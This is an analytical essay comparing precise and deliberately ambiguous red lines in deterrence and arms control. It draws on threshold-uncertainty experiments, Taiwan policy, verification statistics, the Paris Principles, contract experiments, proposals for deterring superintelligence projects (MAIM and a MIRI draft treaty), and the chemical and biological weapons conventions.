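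This is the best historical evidence against vague thresholds, but it is indirect. Altman counted unclear borders, and few of these were unclear because a government wanted to keep its rival guessing. The count also leaves out gray areas that nobody tried to seize. Still, it contradicts the idea that a rival unsure where the line is will keep well away from it, because many states have treated the uncertain zone as the safest place to advance.

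Announcing a line clearly is "no panacea", and a tripwire is often better, according to slides that summarise Altman's research for NSI (2018), a consultancy. A tripwire is a small force that an invader could not avoid fighting, like the Western garrisons in Berlin, but deploying one can provoke the rival. Altman and Miller point out that a state can draw its line against a rival's nuclear programme at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and that a determined rival will look for the weakness in whichever line is chosen. A line at testing, for example, is easy to recognise but allows the rival to assemble an untested bomb.

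### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Economists have tested in the laboratory how people behave when they must stay on the safe side of a threshold they cannot locate. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) describe a game inspired by climate negotiations, which they ran with 400 students in Magdeburg. Each player in a group of ten could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each, and everyone in the group received €0.05 for every chip in the pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

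When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight out of ten groups reached it. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, average contributions fell to 77 chips, about half of what groups gave with a known threshold, although the groups proposed higher targets. Of the 20 groups that played with an uncertain threshold, including ten that were also unsure of the size of the loss, 16 contributed so little that the loss was certain, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it.

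In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges of uncertainty, each centred on 150 chips, and found that the width of the range mattered a great deal.

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
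| 140 to 160 | none | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | none | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | none | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. The theory had predicted a break between this range and the next. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €1 but loses the €0.05 it would have paid back, a net saving of €0.95. Cooperation can hold only if the €15 loss is more than a player would save by ignoring the whole uncertain range, so the range can be at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips, wide. Similarly, the rival in the earlier example gained 0.8 by crossing the whole uncertain range and stayed out of it only if the penalty was larger.

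These results are limited evidence about deterrence between rivals, because a natural threshold differs from one a rival sets. The students were certain to face the penalty if the group fell short, whereas a rival can choose not to punish. A rival can also reduce the uncertainty by talking, or give a warning before the line is reached. The loss in the game fell on all ten players, including those who had contributed, which tempted each to save money at the others' expense. A state under threat bears the whole penalty itself and cannot leave others to prevent it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that where the natural threshold is too uncertain to deter, countries need to design their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions that protect the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol.

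*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that groups cooperate less with an uncertain threshold than with a known one, but more than with no threshold. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* finds that uncertainty damaged cooperation especially severely when players did not even know the odds of where the threshold lay. A state facing an undeclared red line is usually in that position, since nobody tells it how likely the line is to be in any given place.

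### The threat to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a deterrence regime for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, or could lose control of the system and endanger them all. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and use missiles as a last resort. The threat of sabotage would lead each state to hold back.

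In "Superintelligence Strategy", the activity that would trigger sabotage is a "destabilizing AI project". The paper's main example is automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". In its scenario, 10,000 copies of an AI do world-class research at 100 times human speed and design the next generation. Even a tenfold acceleration would fit a decade of progress into a year. But the paper says a state can also expect sabotage if any rival believes that its project poses an unacceptable risk. In effect, each capable rival has its own hidden threshold, and the most nervous government sets the lowest.

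Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out the ladder of sabotage so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war, and they want inspections to separate destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services. But their paper is more specific about the penalties than about the line that would trigger them. In 1962, Kennedy was more specific about the line than the penalties. The Magdeburg results support his approach, since uncertainty about the threshold was ruinous there but uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm.

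The MIRI essay sets out seven conditions for deterrence to work, three of which concern the line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the deterring state must be able to monitor the line, and it must be possible to communicate the line clearly. The other four conditions are that the deterring state has the means to act, that it has the will, that the threatened penalty outweighs the rival's gain, and that the rival responds to incentives. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, and that its biggest weakness is the lack of a clear line.

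Abecassis objects that automated AI research comes too late to serve as the line, because a project that has reached it may need little more time to gain a decisive advantage. Progress towards it is also gradual, which lets a government advance by small steps. Moving the line back to the abilities that make such research possible doesn't help much, because training a model to program well also makes it better at AI research. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

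He would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. He acknowledges that this would hold back useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and raise similar doubts about the line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence, they see no obvious point at which China should act. They also question whether the threat of sabotage is credible. The US government said in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack, which Wildeford and Delaney take to include cyberattacks. China would therefore risk nuclear retaliation if it sabotaged an American data centre.

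Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that automated AI research is a useful red line because in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. They say deterrence doesn't need a precise line announced in advance, and that ambiguity "can be an asset". American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, no rival has tested the limit, and a cyberattack has never taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that the law relies on words like "reasonable". They accept that a line can be too vague, since a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, would mean too little to guide anyone. They propose that states start with ambiguous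 lines and clarify them through continuous talks. If the talks fail, they argue, a first limited act of sabotage will show the rival that it has crossed a line.

The cyber example is a good one, but it also supports the critics. If a vague American threat is enough to keep rivals from attacking power plants, it should also discourage the attacks on power plants that MAIM relies on. The comparison with "reasonable" is weaker, because rival states have no court to apply such a standard. Sabotage may also fail as a message, because *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends forms of it that the victim may not notice. Training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, and engineers who blame a failed run on a software fault will not conclude that their government has crossed a rival's line. Only open attacks can reliably send the message, and they are the most likely to start a larger conflict.

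The dispute also depends on how sabotage would work. In the earlier example the rival suffered a penalty but kept its gains, whereas sabotage is supposed to take the gains away. If it takes them all and does the rival no other harm, and the line is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, the rival does best by going to 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 it would reach with a known line. Hendrycks and Khoja would welcome that result, but the rival now runs a 37.5% risk of attack, whereas it could stop safely at a known line. And if sabotage only delays a project, as Abecassis expects, the rival keeps most of what it was after. By MAIM's own account, the project may bring permanent dominance. Compared with that, a few months' delay is at most a moderate penalty, and a vague threshold does worst when the penalty is moderate.

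Oscar Delaney's later survey of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, still finds no clear red line in AI but gives more weight to ambiguity. He observes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and that Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure nothing would happen. This is a reason to prefer a vague threat to no threat, but it doesn't show that a vague threat works better than a clear one. Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that threats or acts of sabotage will delay AI development by at least six months.

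### What Taiwan's record can prove

Supporters of strategic ambiguity can point out that China has not invaded Taiwan in the more than four decades since the defence treaty ended. That record refutes the claim that a threat must fail unless the state making it has promised a definite response, but it doesn't prove that ambiguity kept the peace. For much of that time, China lacked the ships to carry an invasion force across the strait. It also gained from trade and hoped to win the island without fighting. A clear American promise might have worked just as well, and Richard Haass and David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations called for one in 2020.

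Beijing may not regard American policy on Taiwan as ambiguous. President Joe Biden said four times in 2021 and 2022 that the United States would defend Taiwan, and each time officials replied that the policy had not changed. If Chinese planners have always assumed that American forces would come, the long peace is evidence that a threat they considered clear deterred them.

The defence treaty that the United States and Taiwan signed in December 1954 offers a rough comparison. It named Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores but not the smaller islands that Taiwan held along the Chinese coast. China captured one of those, Yijiangshan, the following month, and did not attack Taiwan itself. This fits Altman's finding that states advance where the commitment is unclear. However, American intentions were also uncertain towards Quemoy, another island that the treaty did not name. In 1958 China shelled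 it for weeks while American warships escorted supplies to it, but China did not attempt a landing and Taiwan kept the island.

The present American policy of ambiguity over Taiwan has not stopped small Chinese advances. Since August 2022 Chinese military aircraft have routinely crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, which they had seldom done before. Those flights would have continued even if the United States had publicly set its threshold at invasion. If it had set the threshold at the median line, Washington would have had to fight over the flights or back down in public.

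Taiwan's example is hard to transfer to AI because the most important threshold there, an invasion, is easy to see. An invasion fleet would take weeks to assemble and would then have to cross about 130 kilometres of open water. An AI laboratory could go from using AI to assist its researchers to using AI to replace them without changing its buildings or chips.

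## The case for precise definitions

Advocates of precise definitions argue that a restriction does little good if the parties can't agree on whether one of them has broken it. They worry about deliberate cheating, but they also fear that each government will believe that it is complying and the other is not.

### Ambiguity and apparent cheating

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) name ambiguous wording as a main source of such disputes. They think states seldom break treaties on purpose. A state that seems to be in breach may lack the means to comply or need more time, but often the treaty does not settle what it requires. Drafters cannot foresee every case, and they use constructive ambiguity to avoid settling some of the disputes they do foresee. This leaves a "zone of ambiguity" in which it is hard to say what the treaty permits.

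Chayes and Chayes give an example from trade. World trade rules forbade import quotas, but American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition. Lawyers in the Nixon administration therefore devised an arrangement in which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their exports. The US government imposed no quota, though the Japanese firms could infer that refusing might have consequences. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke the rules. Where no court can decide, each state can keep its own reading of the rules and try to persuade the others. They judged that nearly all of Washington's yearly charges of Soviet cheating on arms control were open to dispute in this way.

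Precise wording lets inspectors judge whether a state has complied. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, imagine a treaty on a dangerous chemical. If it requires a state to destroy 1,000 tons and inspectors find that only 500 were destroyed, the state has not complied. If it requires the state to destroy "substantial quantities", the inspectors can report the same 500 tons but not whether that is enough. They also could not judge compliance if the state only had to "make efforts to" destroy 1,000 tons, or had to do so unless its national security required otherwise.

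A government that accuses its rival of a violation also has to convince allies and doubters at home. If the agreement sets a figure of 1,000 tons, the government can point to the shortfall, and the rival has to dispute the count. If the wording is "substantial quantities", the government has to defend an interpretation, and the rival can offer a different one while admitting every fact. Vague wording therefore helps the hawks in both capitals. An official who distrusts the other side no longer has to show that something clearly forbidden took place, only to argue that what everyone saw was forbidden, and colleagues who disagree can't use the text to prove the official wrong.

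Chayes and Chayes think that precision in treaties can have drawbacks. They point out that detail creates loopholes, because a list of forbidden things suggests that everything else is allowed. Only a few experts may be able to understand a long text. The 1963 test ban filled two or three pages, whereas the START treaty of 1991 was the size of a telephone book. They cite the broadly worded North Atlantic Treaty, which has lasted although its members promise little more than to maintain their "capacity to resist armed attack". But they say that broad wording works best when there is some confidence in those who will apply it. NATO's members, as allies, mostly have that confidence, while military rivals do not.

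*Convergent Flexibility* (2021) argues that efforts to remove ambiguity can make a law harder to apply to new technology. It distinguishes loose wording that causes disputes from "convergent" loose wording. An advocate of precision could accept this distinction and ask negotiators to test a loose term before signing. If both delegations sort twenty invented cases the same way, the term may be definite enough.

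### What an alarm is worth

Vague wording weakens an accusation. Suppose that one party in ten cheats and that checks catch 90% of cheats. Suppose also that 5% of honest conduct looks suspicious under a precise clause and 30% under a vague one, where more of it falls near the edge of the forbidden activity. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 checks.

| | Precise clause | Vague clause |
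|---|---|---|
| Cheats who set off an alarm | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Honest parties who set off an alarm | 45 of 900 | 270 of 900 |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 90/135, or 67% | 90/360, or 25% |
| The same chance if half of all parties cheat | 95% | 75% |

The inspectors are equally good at catching cheats in both cases, but under the vague clause three in four alarms are false. A government that retaliates after every alarm will therefore mostly punish honest rivals. If it waits until cheating is more likely than not, it will never act on an alarm alone, so cheats will also go unpunished.

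The last row shows why hawks and doves would draw different conclusions from the same report. A dove who thinks that one party in ten cheats and a hawk who thinks that half do will both conclude from an alarm under the precise clause that the party probably cheated. Under the vague clause, only the hawk will reach that conclusion.

A second inspection helps much more if the clause is precise. Suppose that false alarms under the precise clause come from measurement errors, and that a new team's errors are independent of the first team's. Only about two of the 900 honest parties would then fail both inspections, compared with 81 cheats, so 97% of the parties that failed twice would be cheats. Under the vague clause, most false alarms come from doubt about what the words cover. A new team would probably have the same doubt about the same conduct, so a second alarm would add little.

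The percentages are invented, and the example treats every party as either honest or cheating. This second simplification makes the vague clause look better than it would in practice, because some of the 270 parties counted as honest would be borderline cases that no evidence could settle.

### Why better checks can produce weaker evidence

American officials in the Cold War wanted verification systems that would produce unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance. The game theorist Barry O'Neill argued in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that this was the wrong test. An inspector with a better system has more reason to trust a suspicious finding, but also more reason to doubt that the rival is cheating, since a rival that knew about the system would probably not have dared. When the second reason outweighs the first, the evidence becomes less convincing as the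 system improves.

Suppose that, under the precise clause in the example, new sensors catch 95% of cheats and flag only 4% of honest parties. This deters most cheats, so only 2% of parties still cheat. Of 1,000 parties, 20 now cheat, and 19 of them set off an alarm, along with about 39 honest parties. Only a third of alarms are now correct, down from two-thirds. The system is still plainly better, because there are 80 fewer cheats and slightly fewer false alarms. O'Neill's model is subtler because it lets evidence vary by degree, while this example has only an alarm or no alarm.

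His argument is a reason not to judge an agreement only by how often its alarms are right, which is 67% of the time under the precise clause and 25% under the vague one. But it doesn't justify the vague clause. The improved sensors make each alarm weaker evidence of cheating because they reduce cheating, whereas vague wording does so by making honest parties look guilty. Vague wording should also deter less, because cheating raises a party's chance of setting off an alarm from 30% to 90%, compared with 5% to 90% under the precise clause. If every alarm brings a penalty, deterring cheating takes a penalty of about 1.2 times the gain from cheating under the precise clause and about 1.7 times under the vague one.

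### How governments treated firm and flexible wording

Ordinary treaties provide little evidence of whether precise wording changes what states do, because negotiators tend to save loose wording for the duties that governments least want to perform. If states then neglect those duties, the reason could be the loose wording or the burden of the duties themselves.

Linos and Pegram looked for an agreement whose drafters had little chance to make that trade, and chose the Paris Principles. These set out how a country should design a national human rights institution, a public body that promotes human rights and often investigates abuses. In 1991 fifty people from 35 countries, few of them representing governments, met in Paris for three days. Four of them, from institutions in Australia, France, Mexico and the Philippines, privately wrote a draft, which the meeting adopted on the last day without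 debate. In 1993 the UN General Assembly endorsed the text, which is not legally binding, without changes.

Linos and Pegram checked the institutions of 107 countries for 22 safeguards, such as a basis in law or the power to compel testimony. The Principles recommend eight of the safeguards firmly and nine flexibly, and do not mention the other five. Institutions set up before the meeting had on average 63% of the firmly recommended safeguards and 64% of the flexibly recommended ones, and experts later rated both sets of safeguards equally hard to introduce. The drafters had therefore not reserved firm wording for safeguards that were easy to introduce.

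After the meeting, the two groups diverged. A new institution had a 55% chance of including a safeguard that the Principles did not mention and a 74% chance of including one that they recommended firmly. In authoritarian states, the chances were 42% and 81%. Flexible wording made no detectable difference compared with leaving a safeguard out. It may even have done harm in authoritarian states, where the chance that an institution would include a flexibly worded safeguard fell from 64% before the meeting to 44% after it. Linos and Pegram suspect that these governments cut back on the flexible safeguards to compensate for accepting the firm ones. They treat the decline as a tentative finding because the earlier and later institutions belong to different countries.

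Chile's case shows how a government can use loose wording as an excuse. The human rights institution Chile created in 2009 cannot hear complaints from individuals, though most others in Latin America can. A minister defended the omission by pointing out that the Paris Principles did not require this power.

The study is better evidence about optional wording than about vague wording. Linos and Pegram count a provision as flexible if it is vague, optional or conditional, but they sorted provisions mainly by whether the text uses "shall" or "may". Their summary for the political science site Good Authority quotes a firm provision and a flexible one. The firm provision calls for a mandate as broad as possible, which is a vague standard. The flexible one says that institutions "may be authorized to hear and consider complaints", which defines the power clearly and leaves only its adoption optional.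 Governments may have responded more to whether a provision was mandatory than to how precise it was.

Armed rivals also differ from the governments in this study. They can hide weapons, whereas an institution's founding law is public, and they have no equivalent of the network of human rights institutions that graded its members. Linos and Pegram nevertheless expect effects at least as large in other fields, because a state that mistreats its own residents seldom faces retaliation in kind, whereas one that breaks an arms agreement may. They also predict that a state with many hostile neighbours would comply with the firm provisions of an arms control agreement and perhaps disarm less in other ways. If so, rivals should be wary of a text that is precise about one dangerous activity and loose about another.

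### Fixed and flexible contracts

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, studied how people treat each other after agreeing on exact or open terms. They ran a trading game with 328 students in Zurich. Each buyer chose a type of contract, and two sellers then competed for it in an auction. A rigid contract fixed the price, while a flexible one fixed only a minimum and let the buyer later choose a price between that minimum and 140 points. After seeing the price, the seller chose whether to deliver normal or low quality. Low quality reduced the seller's payoff by 5 points and the buyer's by 40, so a seller's only reason to choose it was to punish the buyer.

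Buyers earned more on average with rigid contracts (77.9 points) than with flexible ones (68.9), even though the fixed price was too low for any trade when the seller's costs turned out to be high, which happened in one case out of five. When costs were low, sellers delivered normal quality under 94% of rigid contracts but only 75% of flexible ones, although buyers with flexible contracts paid more (51 points against 41). Fehr and colleagues explain that a seller with a fixed price expected nothing else, while a seller with a price range could hope for a high price and resent a low one. In another version of the experiment, they lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, and sellers delivered normal quality more often. They note that flexible contracts could have been more profitable with different costs and probabilities.

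A vague treaty clause may cause the same kind of resentment, because each government can hope for the reading it prefers. But the flexible contracts were not vague, since both players knew the range and that the buyer would choose. They are closest to a clause that one party has the power to interpret.

A further result makes it harder to apply the experiment to rival states. When Fehr and colleagues replaced the auction with a random draw, sellers delivered normal quality under only 84% of rigid contracts, and rigid contracts no longer earned buyers significantly more. In *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, the same economists told buyers the price before the buyers chose the type of contract, and that share fell to 67%. Sellers apparently blamed the buyer for a low fixed price unless a market had set it. No market sets the terms between two nuclear powers, and each knows exactly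 what terms it is pressing on the other. Precise terms may prevent quarrels over what an agreement means, but a government that thinks its rival imposed them may still look for ways to retaliate.

### A precise draft treaty on AI

The fullest attempt to write exact limits on AI is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Abecassis is also the critic who faulted MAIM for lacking a clear line. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main numerical limits are these:

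| Activity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | forbidden above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Further training of an existing model | forbidden above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Training a new model with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | only with approval and monitoring |
| Keeping AI chips outside a monitored facility | no cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit supports the training limits because sixteen H100s running at half capacity would need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The draft also sets counting rules. For example, if a developer uses a different number format, the higher of two possible totals applies. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>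 FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow.

The draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, since better methods could otherwise make up for smaller training runs. No numerical threshold can define such research, so Scher and colleagues would have a technical body keep a list of approved methods, and monitored training runs could use only those. Governments would look for forbidden work by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

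Even this text relies on vague terms. It defines superintelligence as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody could safely test, and it prohibits activities that "materially advance" towards it. Part of the problem is avoided by a presumption that a party exceeding the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would then have to prove only how much computing the party had used, not what it intended. A similar presumption could help in other agreements where rivals fear a purpose they cannot observe.

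Scher and colleagues warn that their numbers, though their best guesses, "should still be treated only as guesses". Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limits low and would let the parties revise them. Precise limits can still settle whether a state has broken the agreement, even if slightly different numbers would have been safer. But a state could comply and still build something dangerous, or give up a harmless project unnecessarily, and the right limits may shift as training methods improve.

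### Whether rivals would sign

Advocates of constructive ambiguity object that parties may refuse to sign an agreement if they must define everything in it. Scher and colleagues lend this some support by admitting that the political will for the draft treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full agreement. Linos and Pegram also found tentative signs that Pakistan, Iran and China might have set up human rights institutions sooner if the firm parts of the Paris Principles had been looser. Chayes and Chayes add that a loose agreement, which critics often dismiss as the lowest common denominator, may be the start of more serious attention to a problem.

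The objection is strongest where a weak agreement does little harm. Under the Paris Principles, a country that joined on easy terms would at worst have created a weak institution. But a rival that signs a vague limit on weapons may gain an advantage, because the other side may hold back its own programme in return. Having no agreement could then be safer than having one that only the more scrupulous party obeys.

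Negotiators can also make a precise agreement easier to sign by narrowing what it covers. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need. They left underground tests out of the treaty instead of covering them with a vague phrase such as "adequate inspection", and banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The ban largely ended their testing in the atmosphere, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

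## The case for a broad ban with precise, amendable lists

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban made it precise by narrowing it, but supporters of a broad ban with amendable lists think rivals can agree on one that is both broad and precise. They would define the forbidden activity by its purpose, so a state cannot escape the ban by inventing something new. They would also list the clearest cases exactly, so inspectors know what to look for, and let a standing body revise the list as the technology changes.

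The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 show what the lists and the standing body add. Both ban a whole class of weapons, defined by purpose, but only the chemical treaty has lists, compulsory declarations, inspectors and a body to run them, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

### How a ban by purpose works

Diplomats call this kind of ban a general-purpose criterion. Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Phosgene, for example, is used to make plastics and was one of the deadliest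 gases of the First World War. The Convention allows a plastics factory to hold tonnes of it, but counts phosgene in an artillery shell as a chemical weapon.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar test. Article I bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

Both treaties require anyone who holds the material to have a permitted reason for it. The reference to quantities also gives outsiders something to observe, since testing gas masks does not take tonnes of nerve agent. But the permitted purposes are vague. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and if the amount is small, only the people who run the laboratory know whether that is the real reason.

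The chemical treaty deals with part of this problem through three lists, called schedules. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, and the other two cover chemicals with more peaceful uses. A chemical on no schedule is still forbidden as a weapon, because the schedules only determine what states must routinely declare and open to inspection. This answers Chayes and Chayes's objection that a list of forbidden things suggests everything else is allowed.

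| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Ban defined by purpose | yes | yes |
| Lists of agents | three schedules | none |
| Declarations | compulsory | a yearly exchange of information, not legally required |
| Inspections | routine, or at another party's demand | none |
| Where a party can complain | OPCW | UN Security Council |

By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that states had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. They could not have done this with a general-purpose criterion alone, because they would not have known what to count.

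### Adding Novichoks to the schedules

In March 2018 an attacker in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Novichoks are a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed in secret. Russia denied any part in the attack. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, later died after spraying her wrists with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle.

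No schedule mentioned Novichoks by name or was written to cover them. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations to protect intelligence sources and avoid advertising a new class of nerve agent. Negotiators face the same difficulty whenever naming a danger helps others create it.

A single party can block a change to the main text of the convention by voting against it at an amendment conference. The schedules have an easier procedure, in which one objector can delay a change but cannot stop it. A state proposes a change, the head of the OPCW evaluates it, and the 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation, which becomes final if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides. It can do so by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus, according to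 a memo by the Washington think tank FDD (2021).

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks in October 2018. In November, Russia made its own proposal, which included chemicals the United States had studied as weapons during the Cold War. The Council backed the first proposal but rejected the second because its members disagreed about one item. Russia then objected to the first proposal within the 90 days allowed, which sent both to the conference. Russia dropped the disputed item in September 2019, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus that November. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, nearly 20 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

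The delay mattered because a state did not have to declare a Novichok facility it had dismantled before the changes took effect. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018 Russia announced it would demolish the research centre at Shikhany, where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks were first developed.

The two proposals also differed in breadth. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, reports that the Western definition of the two families covers roughly 300 billion possible molecules, even with some variants left out. Russia's version of them covered seven. The broad definition leaves fewer gaps, but it may include chemicals that are not very toxic, and officials who are not chemists will struggle to apply it.

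In August 2020, about ten weeks after the new schedules took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from another Novichok. This agent was not on any schedule, although it combined features of agents the conference had just added. Costanzi and Koblentz had warned in April that one new entry named only a single compound and left similar ones uncovered. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. But the general-purpose criterion still applied, so the poison's absence from the schedules gave nobody a legal defence.

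However, the criterion did not get an answer from Russia. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other states formally questioned Russia about the poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's judgement, did not address their questions. The convention also lets a party demand a challenge inspection of another party's territory, but the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* observes that states have hesitated to use this power over alleged attacks.

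Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, five European governments said laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. Kyiv Post's *'Absurd Insinuations'* reports that Russia denied poisoning him and argued that epibatidine falls outside the convention. The head of the OPCW disagreed, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia's reading is hard to reconcile with Article II, which defines a toxic chemical as "any chemical" that can kill or harm through its action on life processes. This broad wording makes the legal question fairly easy to answer, but other governments still have to establish who used the poison.

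### The exception for law enforcement

The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but does not define law enforcement. On a narrow reading, police may use only riot control agents such as tear gas, whose effects soon pass. On a wider reading, they may use stronger chemicals as long as the types and quantities suit the task.

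Before the convention took effect, the editorial *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention* warned that the treaty's wording had created "an ambiguity in the heart of the Convention". It urged governments to settle the matter while preparing for the treaty's entry into force, but they did not.

In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian special forces ended the siege with a gas based on the opioid fentanyl, which acts on the central nervous system. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* reports that 125 people died from its effects. According to the Acronym Institute's *Use of Gas in Moscow Siege Raises Arms Control Fears* (2002), Russia's health minister gave details of the gas only four days later.

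The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2002) traced the law enforcement exception to one state's wish to protect its use of toxic chemicals in executions. It added that the negotiators had apparently run out of time to require states to declare the chemicals they held for law enforcement. CBW Events' *Tackling ambiguities* (2008) suggested text for that year's review conference, acknowledging that ambiguity in such terms had "contributed to achieving consensus". The exception was therefore constructive ambiguity in a treaty known for its exact lists, and the procedure for amending those lists could not fix it.

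The parties voted on the question in December 2021, 19 years after the siege. The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) declares that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. It passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. Russia and China voted against it.

Opponents said the majority had changed the treaty while claiming to interpret it. Four governments argued in Iran's *Joint Statement on Behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) that the decision amounted to an amendment and should have gone through the amendment procedure. Under that procedure, ten votes against it would have defeated it. Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered, that there were about 10,000 of them, and that the decision would have no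 practical consequences.

Shulgin's complaint that the decision names no chemicals is weak, because a ban based on purpose is supposed to work without a list. The complaint about procedure is stronger. The International Law Commission treats a decision by a treaty's members as an agreed interpretation only if it reflects agreement in substance between the parties. The 85 states in favour were 89% of those voting for or against but only 44% of the convention's 193 parties, and the best-known user of such a chemical was among the opponents. The vote did not produce an agreed interpretation, although critics can cite the decision if a government uses an aerosol of this kind again.

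### Whether better wording would have helped in biology

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

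More exact wording would have made no difference, because nobody could have read Article I as permitting tonnes of weaponised anthrax. The arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg takes a similar view of Russia today, saying in *The Unravelling* (2026) that it "does not care" about the chemical or biological convention.

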